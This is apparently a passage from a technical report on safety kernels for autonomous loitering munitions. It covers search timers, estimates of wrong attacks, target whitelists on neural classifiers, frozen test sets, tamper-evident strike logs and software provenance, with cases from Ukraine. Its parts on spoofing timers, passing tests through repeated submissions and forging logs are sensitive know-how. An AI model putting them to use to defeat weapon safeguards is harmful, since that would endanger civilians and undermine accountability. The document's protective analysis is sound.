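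| Loss of the radio link | Allows a long flight under supervision | Brief reconnections may keep resetting it |
| Last sighting of the target | Reflects how old the intelligence is | Someone must enter the time correctly |

Wind can greatly affect how long a munition has to search. A munition that flies at 25 metres per second needs about 13 minutes to reach a search area 20 km away in still air. With a 10 m/s headwind it needs 22 minutes, and with an equal tailwind it needs less than 10. If a 30-minute clock starts at launch, the munition has about 8 minutes left to search in the headwind and 20 minutes in the tailwind.

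A clock that starts on entry avoids this, but a spoofer can keep that clock from starting by keeping the munition's reported position outside the area. The kernel should therefore run both clocks and end the search when either expires. If it also runs a clock from the loss of the link, only an authenticated command from the operator should reset that clock. If reconnecting were enough, a link that works for one second every few minutes could keep the munition searching without meaningful supervision.

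The kernel should count time with its own oscillator, because a spoofer can falsify the time carried by satellite signals. It also needs to store the elapsed time where a power failure will not erase it. If the kernel restarts and cannot find a valid record, it should treat the time limit as expired. The mission software must have no command that resets or pauses the count.

### What happens when time runs out

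When the time limit expires, the kernel should block new attacks and start the fallback sequence, such as flying to a disposal point. An attack already in progress is harder to handle. A munition flying at 25 m/s, 500 m from its target, needs 20 seconds to reach it. If the limit expires in the last two seconds of the attack, the munition may be too low to climb away. The kernel should therefore allow an attack to begin only if the munition can complete it before the deadline.

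The munition also needs enough energy for the fallback, which limits how long it can search:

> longest search = endurance − flight to the area − flight to the disposal point − reserve

A munition with an endurance of 60 minutes can search for at most 33 minutes if it needs 13 minutes to fly out, 8 minutes to fly to the disposal point and a 6-minute reserve. If a commander sets the search timer to 45 minutes, the battery could fail before the munition reaches the disposal point, and it would come down wherever that happened. The kernel can calculate the limit before launch and reject the setting.

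The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would allow a weaker arrangement, because its "and/or" wording would let a radio command to stop replace an automatic mechanism. An enemy can jam that command, and an automatic timer is most needed when nobody can contact the weapon.

An electric drone can't stay in the air once its battery is empty, and no software update can change that. But this limit on flight time is loose, because designers choose batteries for range and usually want as much endurance as possible. The limit also increases if someone fits a larger battery or an update makes the drone fly more efficiently.

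A munition can remain dangerous after it lands. If a drone with a 250 watt-hour battery lands with 5 per cent of its charge left, it cannot fly much further, but a camera trigger and fuze that together draw 50 milliwatts could run for ten days. A munition that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle may also meet the definition of a mine in Amended Protocol II, which covers munitions on or near the ground that are designed to explode in the presence of a person or vehicle. An update that adds this behaviour could therefore make the weapon subject to mine law without any change to the airframe. The kernel can prevent this behaviour by cutting power to the fuze as soon as the munition lands.

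### Estimating wrong attacks from search time

A time limit reduces how many civilian objects the weapon encounters, and each encounter is a chance for a mistake. A simple formula estimates the expected number of wrong attacks:

> *N* = *v* × *w* × *t* × *c* × *m*

- *v* is the weapon's speed.
- *w* is the swath, meaning the width of the strip of ground that its sensors cover.
- *t* is the search time.
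- *c* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre.
- *m* is the misidentification rate, meaning the share of those vehicles that the weapon mistakes for a permitted target and attacks.

At 25 m/s with a 200 m swath, the weapon covers 6 km² in 20 minutes. If there are five civilian vehicles per km², it passes 30 of them. If it misidentifies 1 per cent of these as targets, it makes an average of 0.3 wrong attacks per mission, or about three in every ten missions. A five-minute search covers 1.5 km² and reduces the average to 0.075.

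These results depend on several assumptions:

- **The weapon can attack repeatedly.** It keeps searching after each attack.
- **It covers new ground throughout.** If it circles over the same vehicles, the formula may overcount, because the software may classify each one the same way every time. If each new angle gives the software a fresh chance to make a mistake, the formula is closer to correct.
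- **The density is right for the ground it covers.** A drone that follows a road will pass more vehicles than the average for the district. At 50 vehicles per km², the 20-minute figure rises from 0.3 to 3.
- **The misidentification rate is constant.** The 1 per cent here is only an illustration, since real rates depend on the recognition software and the conditions.
- **Every vehicle counts once.** The formula counts attacks, so it doesn't measure how many people are in each vehicle or nearby.

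The formula gives only a rough estimate, but it is useful for setting a timer and for checking that setting when an update changes another part of the weapon. If a new recognition model raises the misidentification rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected number of wrong attacks in a 20-minute search rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The search would have to be cut to just under seven minutes to bring the number back to 0.3.

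An update can also change speed or swath. If it makes the weapon search at 40 m/s, the figure rises to 0.48. A kernel that measures speed and height can prevent this rise by limiting the area searched. In this example, it would end the search after 6 km², however quickly the weapon covered that area. It would still need a time limit, because vehicles move and the commander's information becomes outdated.

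### What a cap of one engagement changes

A munition that explodes on its first target can make at most one wrong attack, so the useful figure is the probability that it makes one. If mistakes are independent and the area contains no real targets, that probability is 1 − e^(−*N*), which is 26 per cent for *N* = 0.3 and 7 per cent for *N* = 0.075.

The cap makes little difference on a short search, because a second mistake is unlikely anyway. It matters much more on a long one. Over three hours, the same weapon would cover 54 km² and, without a cap, make 2.7 wrong attacks on average. A cap of one keeps the average below one, but the weapon would still have a 93 per cent chance of making a wrong attack.

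Real targets change the result again, because a munition that attacks a tank can't go on to attack a bus. Suppose the area has one tank for every two square kilometres and the munition recognises 80 per cent of those it passes. In each square kilometre it will then, on average, find 0.4 tanks and make 0.05 mistakes, so one attack in nine will be wrong.

| Outcome for a single-use munition | 20-minute search | 5-minute search |
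|---|---|---|
| Wrong attack, no tanks in the area | 26% | 7% |
| Wrong attack, tanks in the area | 10% | 5% |
| Correct attack, tanks in the area | 83% | 44% |

Shortening the search reduces both correct and wrong attacks, and one in nine attacks is still wrong. Commanders will therefore resist short timers, which opponents can also wait out more easily.

The munition is most dangerous to civilians once the tanks have left, because it can attack only once and no tanks remain for it to hit instead. This is a good reason to base the search deadline on when the tanks were last seen. If reconnaissance spotted them at noon and they could plausibly have left by 12:40, the search should end by 12:40, even if the munition launched late.

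A cap on each munition also does not limit the whole operation. If an army sends 100 single-use munitions to each search a separate area for 20 minutes and all the tanks have left, it should expect about 26 wrong attacks. A cap on the whole group would require the munitions to share a running count, which jamming can prevent. The commander can instead launch fewer munitions at a time and check the results before sending more.

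For reusable weapons, the kernel has to count each weapon release or burst of fire it permits, rather than rely on the mission software to report an attack. Someone must also define an engagement, since a gun may fire several bursts at one truck. Counting every burst as an engagement is stricter and avoids having to judge whether two bursts had the same target. For a drone that drops bombs, the crew can enforce the cap physically by loading only as many bombs as the commander has authorised.

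## Restricting attack to listed classes of target

A target whitelist may have only a few entries, such as air-defence radars or tanks, so engineers can lock it into a safety kernel as easily as a geofence. Applying it is harder because the weapon must classify each object it detects, and its accuracy varies greatly with the sensor. The misidentification rate in the earlier estimate of wrong attacks depends on this accuracy.

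### Recognition by physical signature

The Harpy carries a receiver that homes on radar transmissions. Seekers of this type typically measure the frequency, length and spacing of the pulses and compare them with a stored library of radar types. The library is needed to tell one radar from another, since airports, weather services and ships also use radar. Part of this whitelist is a hard-coded limit, because no update or error in the library can make the receiver respond to an object that transmits no radar pulses, such as a bus or a house.

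The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that search for armoured vehicles. Each shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. SMArt 155 combines an infrared sensor with a small radar and a radiometer, which measures natural microwave emission. Metal appears cold to a radiometer because it reflects the sky. BONUS combines infrared sensors with a laser that measures an object's height profile. If the readings fit an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof. A submunition that finds no target should self-destruct.

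These submunitions also search very little ground. At five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, a circle 200 m across (about 0.03 km²) contains an average of 0.16, compared with the 30 that a loitering munition passed in the earlier 20-minute search. Much of the protection for civilians comes from this small area, because a lorry with a hot engine is also a large, warm metal object and could be mistaken for a target.

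Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, uses a radar at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 mm. At that wavelength, an antenna 15 cm wide produces a beam just over one degree across, or about 21 m wide at one kilometre. This is too coarse to form a picture of a tank, but radar can measure distance more finely. A radar with a bandwidth of 500 megahertz can separate echoes 30 cm apart, which gives a profile of the vehicle along the line of sight. The missile compares the echoes with stored patterns. British aircrews in Afghanistan had to choose each target themselves, so a later version added a laser seeker that follows a spot of light the crew places on the target.

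| Weapon | What the sensors measure | What the list consists of | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar pulses | Stored pulse patterns | A civilian radar with similar pulses |
| SMArt 155 and BONUS | Heat, plus radar or laser readings | Ranges of heat, size and height | A lorry with a hot engine |
| Brimstone in radar mode | Radar echoes | Stored echo patterns | A large farm machine |
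| Drone with a learned detector | Camera pixels | Names of classes in the training data | Anything that resembles the training images |

None of these sensors reveals which army a vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, so a weapon that recognised both types perfectly could still attack its own side. A perfect classifier of vehicle types would also fail to detect that a crew was trying to surrender.

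### Learned detectors on drones in Ukraine

Most current drones carry a camera, and their software recognises objects with a neural network trained on labelled images. For each object it detects, the network outputs a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. To apply a whitelist, the weapon checks that the label is on the list and that the score exceeds a threshold.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. Use has since grown. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision that already strike enemy targets. Many of them help only at the end of an attack. In May 2026, the Ukrainian news site UNITED24 Media described drones that lock on to vehicles or people in the last several hundred metres and continue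 the strike despite jamming. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

Russia's V2U is a reported exception. Ukrainian experts cited by the news agency RBC-Ukraine say it has a range of 100 km and believe it is entering mass production, but they credit it only with partial autonomous navigation.

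RBC-Ukraine also describes the TFL-1, a $50 to $100 Ukrainian guidance module that around 20 brigades use. One of its three modes uses a neural network for armoured targets, which resembles a whitelist with one entry. The manufacturer has locked the module so that it won't work on Russian drones, so a module at this price can include at least one kind of lock.

The published results for these systems do not measure how well they would enforce a whitelist. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with modules from the TFL-1's manufacturer. That rate measures how often drones reached targets that pilots had chosen. The Ukrainian ministry says that Avengers Labs, its platform for training AI models, detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams. The ministry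 gives no false-alarm rate with that figure, which matters because a program could detect all the equipment by flagging every object on the screen.

Avengers Labs has an unusually large training dataset of 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Janes (2026), a defence news service, reports that Britain gained access under an agreement signed on 24 August 2026 and is considering using the data for target identification.

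### A test on unfamiliar military footage

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few detailed public tests, and comes from a European group that included several defence companies. The group ran eight families of publicly available detectors on footage that none of the detectors could have encountered in training. The footage contained 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The vehicles included T-72s, BMP-1s, howitzers, cars and vans, and trees or rain partly hid some of them.

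The researchers scored each detector by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms across all confidence thresholds. The best detector scored 29.3 per cent, where a perfect one would score 100. For small objects filmed from the air, no detector reached 10 per cent on a stricter measure that requires more accurate bounding boxes.

These figures probably understate what a specialised military system can do, because the models had no military training data and some lost marks when their bounding boxes left out a tank's gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. However, the test was easier than applying a whitelist because it merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class. A detector got full credit for finding a tank even if it could not have told the tank from a bus.

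The result for small objects matters because vehicles look small until a drone is close. The test counted an object as small if it covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the network processes images 640 pixels wide, as in this test. A vehicle seven metres long would span 32 pixels at about 120 m, which a drone flying at 40 m/s covers in three seconds. A 10-degree lens extends the distance to about 800 m but shows much less ground at once.

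Conditions also affect accuracy. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) notes that an existing collection of military drone images omits many real-world situations, and extends the comparison to thermal and night-time images. Recognition in radar images faces similar problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey, lists low false-alarm rates and the ability to handle new categories of target among the field's requirements.

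### Why locking the list does not fix the targets

An update to the mission software affects a geofence and a whitelist differently, although the two look alike in a settings file. The update changes neither the geofence's boundary nor the test of whether the weapon is inside it.

Let *L* be a whitelist's locked list of classes, *y* an image of an object, and *f*₁ the classifier in version 1 of the mission software. The whitelist permits an attack on the object if *f*₁(*y*) is in *L*. After the next update, the same rule uses *f*₂. If *L* includes "tank", and *f*₁ labelled a tractor "tractor" but *f*₂ labels it "tank", the tractor becomes a permitted target even though nobody has edited the list.

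Such side effects can be large. Liezenga and colleagues gave each detector further training on civilian drone images to improve its performance on aerial footage. One detector's score on aerial footage rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, but its score on ground footage fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. Another detector's score on ground footage fell from 26.7 to 10.6 per cent. A developer who tested only on aerial footage would have approved both updates.

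The meaning of a class can also change during labelling. Suppose soldiers start welding steel plates to pickup trucks, and the people who label new images mark these trucks as armoured vehicles. The next version of the classifier may then apply the label to an ordinary pickup with a metal roof rack. The whitelist entry would still read "armoured vehicle", but it would cover more civilian traffic.

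To make a learned whitelist as stable as a geofence, engineers would have to put the classifier in the safety kernel and stop updating it. The classifier would then become less useful as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage. The kernel would also need a powerful processor and a direct connection to the camera, and engineers would have to verify a neural network.

### Objects that are not in the training data

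A closed-set classifier must place everything it examines in one of the classes it learned. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey of how machine-learning systems cope with unfamiliar inputs, describes this as the traditional approach. It suits tasks where every input belongs to a known class, such as sorting five kinds of parcel. On a battlefield, however, a classifier that has learned only tanks, troop carriers, trucks and cars must label a combine harvester as one of them.

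The confidence score may give no warning. Many classifiers calculate a raw score *z* for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

> probability of class *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) / (sum of e^(*zⱼ*) over all classes *j*)

Suppose the harvester's raw scores are 5 for tank, 2 for troop carrier, 2 for truck and 1 for car. The formula gives a probability of about 89 per cent for tank. Scores of 1, −2, −2 and −3 would give the same probability, because only the differences between scores matter. The harvester may resemble a tank only slightly and still receive a high probability for tank, if it resembles the other classes even less.

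Object detectors can also report nothing. This helps with hedges and houses, because they often appear as background in the training images. It is less dependable for a vehicle that appears in none of those images.

Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, a 2025 paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, defines the task formally. The classifier is trained on a set of known classes and may later receive examples from other classes. It must correctly label examples from the known classes and return "unknown" for the rest.

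A common method uses the values the network computes for each image just before its final scores. Engineers record where the training examples of each class cluster, and the classifier rejects a new object if it falls too far from every cluster. According to the survey, this method has rejected many unfamiliar images, including some designed to mislead the network, but the problem remains difficult because the range of possible unknown objects is extremely large.

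A weapon should not attack an object classified as "unknown". This rule fits a whitelist well, but each retraining moves the clusters, so engineers have to set the rejection distance again for every version. With the old distance, a retrained network might accept objects that the previous version rejected.

### A false alarm for every true one

Even a good detector can make many wrong attacks when most vehicles are civilian. Suppose an area contains 2 armoured vehicles and 98 civilian ones. The detector recognises 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. If it examines each vehicle once, it will on average produce:

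- 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 true alarms
- 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 false alarms

Slightly more than half of its alarms are therefore false. Yet it labels about 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would do just as well on that measure.

The share of alarms that are correct is called the precision. If *a* is the armoured share of the vehicles, *d* the detection rate and *r* the false-alarm rate, then:

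> precision = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*r*)

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the mix of vehicles.

| Armoured | Civilian | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 2 | 98 | 1.9 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

This detector would look excellent on a test range with equal numbers of tanks and cars, but with the same software, about half of its alarms would be wrong on a road behind the front.

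Even if the detector found both armoured vehicles every time, its precision would rise only from 49 to 51 per cent. To reach 90 per cent with the original detection rate, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2 to about 0.2 per cent. By the earlier rule for testing, confirming that rate would require running the detector on about 1,400 civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

### A second check that stays the same

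One partial remedy is to add to the kernel a simple check that stays the same through every update. The weapon may attack only if the current classifier gives the object a listed label and the object passes the fixed check. An update can still change which objects get a listed label, but it cannot lead to an attack on an object that fails the check.

Size is a good candidate for a hard-coded limit, because a sensor can estimate an object's length from its distance and the angle it spans. If the distance estimate is wrong by up to 20 per cent, a 7 m tank could measure as little as 5.6 m and a 4.5 m car as much as 5.4 m. A minimum length of 5.5 m would pass the tank and reject the car, along with people and motorcycles. The limit works best when the sensor views the target from above, since a tank viewed from the front spans only about 3.5 m.

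Setting a maximum that excludes buses is harder. A T-72's hull is about 7 m long, but its gun extends the total to about 9.5 m. With the same 20 per cent error, the system could measure the tank at 11.4 m and a 12-metre bus at 9.6 m. Many lorries would pass both limits.

Requiring a heat signature can exclude parked cars with cold engines, but it also excludes parked tanks and passes any lorry that has just been driven. Requiring radio or radar emissions is very selective, but it suits only targets that transmit. *FDCT*, a 2025 paper, uses a learned system to combine visible and infrared images and classify vehicles such as T-72s, BMP-2s and pickups. This may improve accuracy, but it does not replace a fixed check, because retraining can change how the system uses both sensors.

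The benefit depends on whether the two checks fail on different objects. Suppose the second check passes 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles that the detector flags and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. In the example with 98 civilian vehicles, true alarms fall to 1.71 and false alarms to 0.20, so precision rises from 49 to about 90 per cent. But the civilian vehicles that the detector wrongly flags may mostly be large, hot lorries. If half of them also pass the second check, precision rises only to 64 per cent.

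The kernel must also take its own measurements, or an update could corrupt the label and the check together.

### Frozen tests and abstention

A frozen test set is a fixed collection of images on which every new version must reach a pass mark before release. A military test authority could hold it so that developers never train on it. The pass mark should apply separately to each class, viewpoint and type of weather, because an average can hide the kind of loss that Liezenga and colleagues measured. The set should contain many harvesters, buses, ambulances and other civilian vehicles, including types missing from the training data.

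Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 3,316 frames from 80 videos provide much less evidence than 3,316 separate scenes. The authority would therefore need 1,400 different civilian vehicles for the 1,400 trials in the earlier example.

Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers submit 17 such versions in a year, about one every three weeks, the chance that at least one gets through is 58 per cent. Developers may also learn from each failure what the test contains. The authority can reduce both problems by reporting only pass or fail and by regularly adding fresh images, while keeping the old ones so that versions remain comparable. The test needs fresh images anyway, because a set collected last winter will not contain this summer's vehicles, camouflage or decoys.

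Abstention means declining to attack when the evidence is weak. The simplest form is a higher confidence threshold. If a stricter threshold lowered the detection rate from 95 to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the example area would produce 1.4 true alarms and 0.2 false ones. Precision would be about 88 per cent, but the weapon would miss more tanks. Commanders may accept those misses more readily for a munition that can keep searching than for one that has a few seconds before impact.

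Like the rejection distance, a threshold does not carry over safely from one version to the next. When one network gives a score of 0.9, it might be right nine times in ten, while a retrained network giving the same score might be right only seven times in ten. If the threshold is in the kernel, developers need to check on the frozen set that the retrained network's scores still correspond to the same accuracy.

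Requiring the classifier to give the same result across several frames can remove brief errors caused by shadows or blur, but it helps much less with a tractor that resembles a tank from every angle along the drone's path.

### Why a whitelist does not select a target

Even with a perfect whitelist, the weapon still chooses between individual targets, so it counts as autonomous under the Department of Defense directive. A list entry such as "T-72" is not a specific target group, which the directive defines as "a discrete group of potential targets". The directive does not define how narrow a group must be. Just Security reads the directive's examples as suggesting that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The department could clarify this in the annual reviews ordered in June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the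 directive's first fixed revision cycle.

The distinction between a list and the objects it covers also affects oversight of updates. Under the directive, a substantial difference in "intended target sets" can be a reason for a new senior review. Adding artillery to a list of tanks would visibly change the intended set. If a retrained classifier began to label tractors as tanks, the intended set would stay the same, so officials would have to discover the change through testing.

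## Recording software versions and sensor data for investigations after a strike

If testing doesn't reveal that a retrained classifier mislabels civilian vehicles, the army may learn of the fault only after a strike. Suppose an autonomous drone hits a civilian van and destroys itself in the attack. The unit that launched it was using three versions of the mission software that week. An investigator has to find out which version was on board and why the drone attacked the van.

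Without records, the investigator can only estimate how likely it is that each software version caused the strike. Suppose 50 per cent of that week's drones flew with version A, 40 per cent with B and 10 per cent with C. Later tests show that A and B mistake 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, and C mistakes 6 per cent. If each of 100 drones passed one civilian vehicle, the expected number of wrong attacks would be 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. Version C is the most likely cause, but the probability is only 40 per cent, which may be enough to justify withdrawing C but not to explain this strike.

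### What the record needs to contain

The sizes below are estimates for a 30-minute flight.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the safety kernel, mission software and model weights | Which version flew? | 96 bytes |
| Limit settings, such as the geofence and target whitelist | Was the van inside the envelope? | 200 bytes |
| Who loaded the software and settings, and when | Did someone widen a limit? | 200 bytes |
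| Position and its uncertainty, ten times a second | Had spoofing or drift shifted the fence? | 0.7 MB |
| Each detection, with its label and confidence score | How did the classifier label the van? | 3 MB |
| The exact images behind the decision to attack | Would another version have attacked? | 12 MB |
| Each intervention by the monitor | Had the monitor already rejected an attack? | A few KB |
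| Each step in arming the warhead | When did the warhead become live, and on what command? | Under 1 KB |

The detections figure is based on 50 detections a second at 32 bytes each, and the image figure is based on ten uncompressed frames of 640 by 640 pixels. The total is about 16 MB, which fits on a cheap memory card.

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 method. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies software more dependably than a version name, which a developer may forget to change after a small fix. The model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) need their own hash, because retraining can change them while the surrounding program stays the same.

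A hash identifies a file but can't recreate it, so the developer must also keep a copy of every version. A recognition model with 10 million weights of two bytes each takes up 20 MB. A year's archive would take up about 340 MB at one version every three weeks.

If an aircraft changes software in flight, its log needs a version entry at every switch as well as at launch. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an April 2026 test in which a Northrop Grumman aircraft switched among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight.

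### Detecting changes to the record

Several people may have a reason to alter the record, including the developer of a faulty version, a crew that widened a geofence, and an enemy who has captured the wreck. Engineers can make alterations detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain:

> *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value, *h₀*, is the hash of the record made before launch. If someone changes the label in entry 40 from "van" to "armoured vehicle", *h₄₀* changes, and so does every value after it. An investigator who has a genuine copy of any of those later values will find the mismatch.

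The investigator needs that genuine copy because a forger can recalculate the whole chain. The kernel can instead sign its entries, as a manufacturer signs firmware. But according to one reply in the forum thread *Does ArduPilot support log encryption?*, ArduPilot has no log signing partly because an attacker who holds the hardware could produce false signed logs.

Changing the key after every entry reduces this problem. Before launch, the kernel and a records office outside the unit share a secret key. The kernel uses the key to calculate an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Recovering a key from its hash is impractical, so someone who extracts the current key from a wreck can forge later entries but not earlier ones. The records office can check every entry with the original key. It could also forge them, so it should not report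 to the unit or the developer.

Deleting entries from the end is harder to detect, because the shortened chain is still consistent. A drone that returns can write a closing entry after landing, but a munition that explodes cannot, so the kernel should record each step in arming the warhead before carrying it out. If a munition exploded but its log has no arming entry, the memory was damaged, someone deleted the entry, or a command reached the warhead without passing through the kernel.

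These methods protect entries only after the kernel has written them. If the mission software passes a wrong label to the kernel, the chain will preserve the wrong label.

### Preserving the record when the weapon explodes

The cheapest protection is a registry that the crew fills in before launch and that stays on the ground, where the explosion can't destroy it. An entry with the hashes, limit settings, names and serial number takes about 1 KB, so an army that launches 1,000 munitions a day would add about 365 MB a year. To stop crews from skipping the entry, the registry can issue a code that the kernel requires before it lets the warhead arm. A unit without a network connection can keep its registry on a tablet and copy it to the records office later, but until then the tablet holds the only copy.

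The investigator also has to match the wreckage to an entry. Stamping the serial number on several metal parts would help, since some fragments usually survive. If no number is legible, the time and place of the strike may narrow the search to a few munitions.

A registry can establish which version flew, but explaining the attack requires data from the flight. The munition can send some of this data by radio. A 100-byte summary every second, with the position, the latest detection and the current hash chain value, adds up to 180 KB in 30 minutes. Investigators can later check a recovered log against the transmitted hash values. Sending the full log is much harder. According to PX4's *Logging*, streaming its standard log requires a link of about 50 KB a second, such as Wi-Fi, which is 500 times the rate of the summary.

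The remaining 16 MB or so has to stay on the weapon. Airliners carry recorders that survive crashes and fires, but these weigh several kilograms and don't sit beside a warhead. Designers could put a munition's memory chip in a small steel case in the tail, or have the munition eject the chip just before impact. Only tests with live warheads would show how often the chip survived. Even a surviving chip might land where investigators can't go. On-board memory is most useful for drones that return and for munitions that fail to explode.

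### What PX4 and ArduPilot log by default

Both autopilots already record much of what an investigator needs. PX4 logs data while the motors are enabled. It writes about 50 KB a second to a memory card, or 90 MB in 30 minutes, and deletes the oldest logs when space runs short.

PX4's *ULog File Format* lists the identifying details in each log, including the commit (which identifies a saved state of the source code), the release number, the circuit board, the compiler version and a unique vehicle number. The log also contains the parameter values at the start and any later changes. ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists similar fields. ArduPilot can also log GPS glitches, periods with no position source and, for some receivers, an indicator of likely jamming. These records would help an investigator judge whether a geofence had shifted.

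The main gap is that the version fields identify the autopilot's software but not the recognition model on the companion computer. All three versions in the example could therefore produce autopilot logs with identical version fields. A commit also identifies source code rather than the finished program, so two different programs can carry the same identifier if a builder edits the code without saving the change as a new commit.

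Several smaller details could also defeat an investigation:

- PX4 offers a very small "mission log" for purposes such as regulatory compliance. According to PX4, this log includes the software version but leaves out the parameters, so it would not show whether someone had changed a maximum distance.
- Some boards have no memory card. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* puts their typical storage at 16 MB, which would last just over five minutes at 50 KB a second. If the current log is the only file when the memory fills, logging stops. A munition that takes 13 minutes to reach its search area could then record part of the outward flight and none of the attack.
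- PX4 files a log under a session number instead of a date if the vehicle has no valid time. That can happen when jamming blocks satellite signals, and it makes the log harder to match to a strike.
- Most of the memory cards that PX4's developers tested pause several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds each time. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 12 m in 300 milliseconds, and an explosion would destroy any data still waiting to reach the card. The rest of the log stays readable.

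Logging is also easy to turn off. In the ArduPilot thread, another reply recommends disabling logging so that unauthorised people can't read the logs, since a drone can fly stably without it. A weapon's kernel should therefore keep its own log that neither the mission software nor the crew can disable.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other strikes in the city. The drones had no antennas, and each contained an Nvidia minicomputer. Officials said the computer's data was unencrypted, so they could view the terrain images it used for navigation.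 They also said its code showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise, such as propane tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Some of the AI-guided drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Reporters photographed the computers in two of them, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

This is good evidence that the drones could select a target without an operator. But the investigators reconstructed how Russia had prepared the drones, and the published accounts mention no log of what the fatal drone detected or decided. Ukrainian experts think the drone was most likely heading for propane tanks. A log could have shown whether it had selected a tank before it hit the wall or was still navigating by its stored images. The interpretation also comes mainly from one side in the war.

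The target list can help investigators explain a strike even if the drone kept no log. If the developers trained the drone to attack propane tanks at petrol stations, then they intended an attack on such a tank, and it was not a classification error. This difference affects who is legally responsible, and an investigator who knew only the version number would miss it.

Piloted drones can leave video evidence of a strike. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target* (Bellini, 2026) describes footage that Russian military channels published as the "elimination" of enemy forces in eastern Ukraine. Independent monitors then realised that the target was a young civilian. The footage reached the ground before the drone exploded because the pilot needed live video to steer, but an autonomous drone with no antenna sends no video.

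The number of cases makes standard, machine-readable records more valuable. Ukraine's prosecutor general has counted more than 16,000 proceedings over drone attacks on civilians, according to UNN's *С начала полномасштабной войны зафиксировано более 16 тыс. производств* (2026). Investigators can't examine that many wrecks as closely as the ones in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic methods also lag behind drone technology. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Drone Forensics* covers only commercial and consumer drones, and *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* warns that forensic tools aren't keeping up with frequent firmware updates, encryption and data wiping.

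### Tracing a version back to its source

Once investigators know the hash of the software that flew, they need to find out where that software came from. An American instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 should make this easier. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued under the name that the Department of Defense now uses, covers firmware as well as ordinary programs. It requires three kinds of machine-readable evidence:

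- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the program's components;
- provenance, meaning a verifiable history of the software's origin and how its developers built it;
- pedigree, meaning a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody.

Developers must use an automated build process that protects the software from tampering. Suppose the registry shows the hash of the program that was running on the drone that hit the van. If the provenance record includes that hash, the investigator can trace the program to its source code and build process and compare it with the previous version. If the build is reproducible, another team can compile the same source and check that the hash matches.

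The instruction also requires a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that developers used "to generate or test software". This requirement appears to be aimed at AI tools that help write code. It doesn't clearly cover the images used to train a weapon's classifier, which may be the most important information when a new model mislabels a van. The instruction's definition of software doesn't mention model weights either, although it is broad enough for the department to include them.

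Research and prototype software is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. If a unit takes an experimental version into combat, the rules apply from then on, but its developers may not have kept the necessary build records. Parts of the department can also request exceptions.

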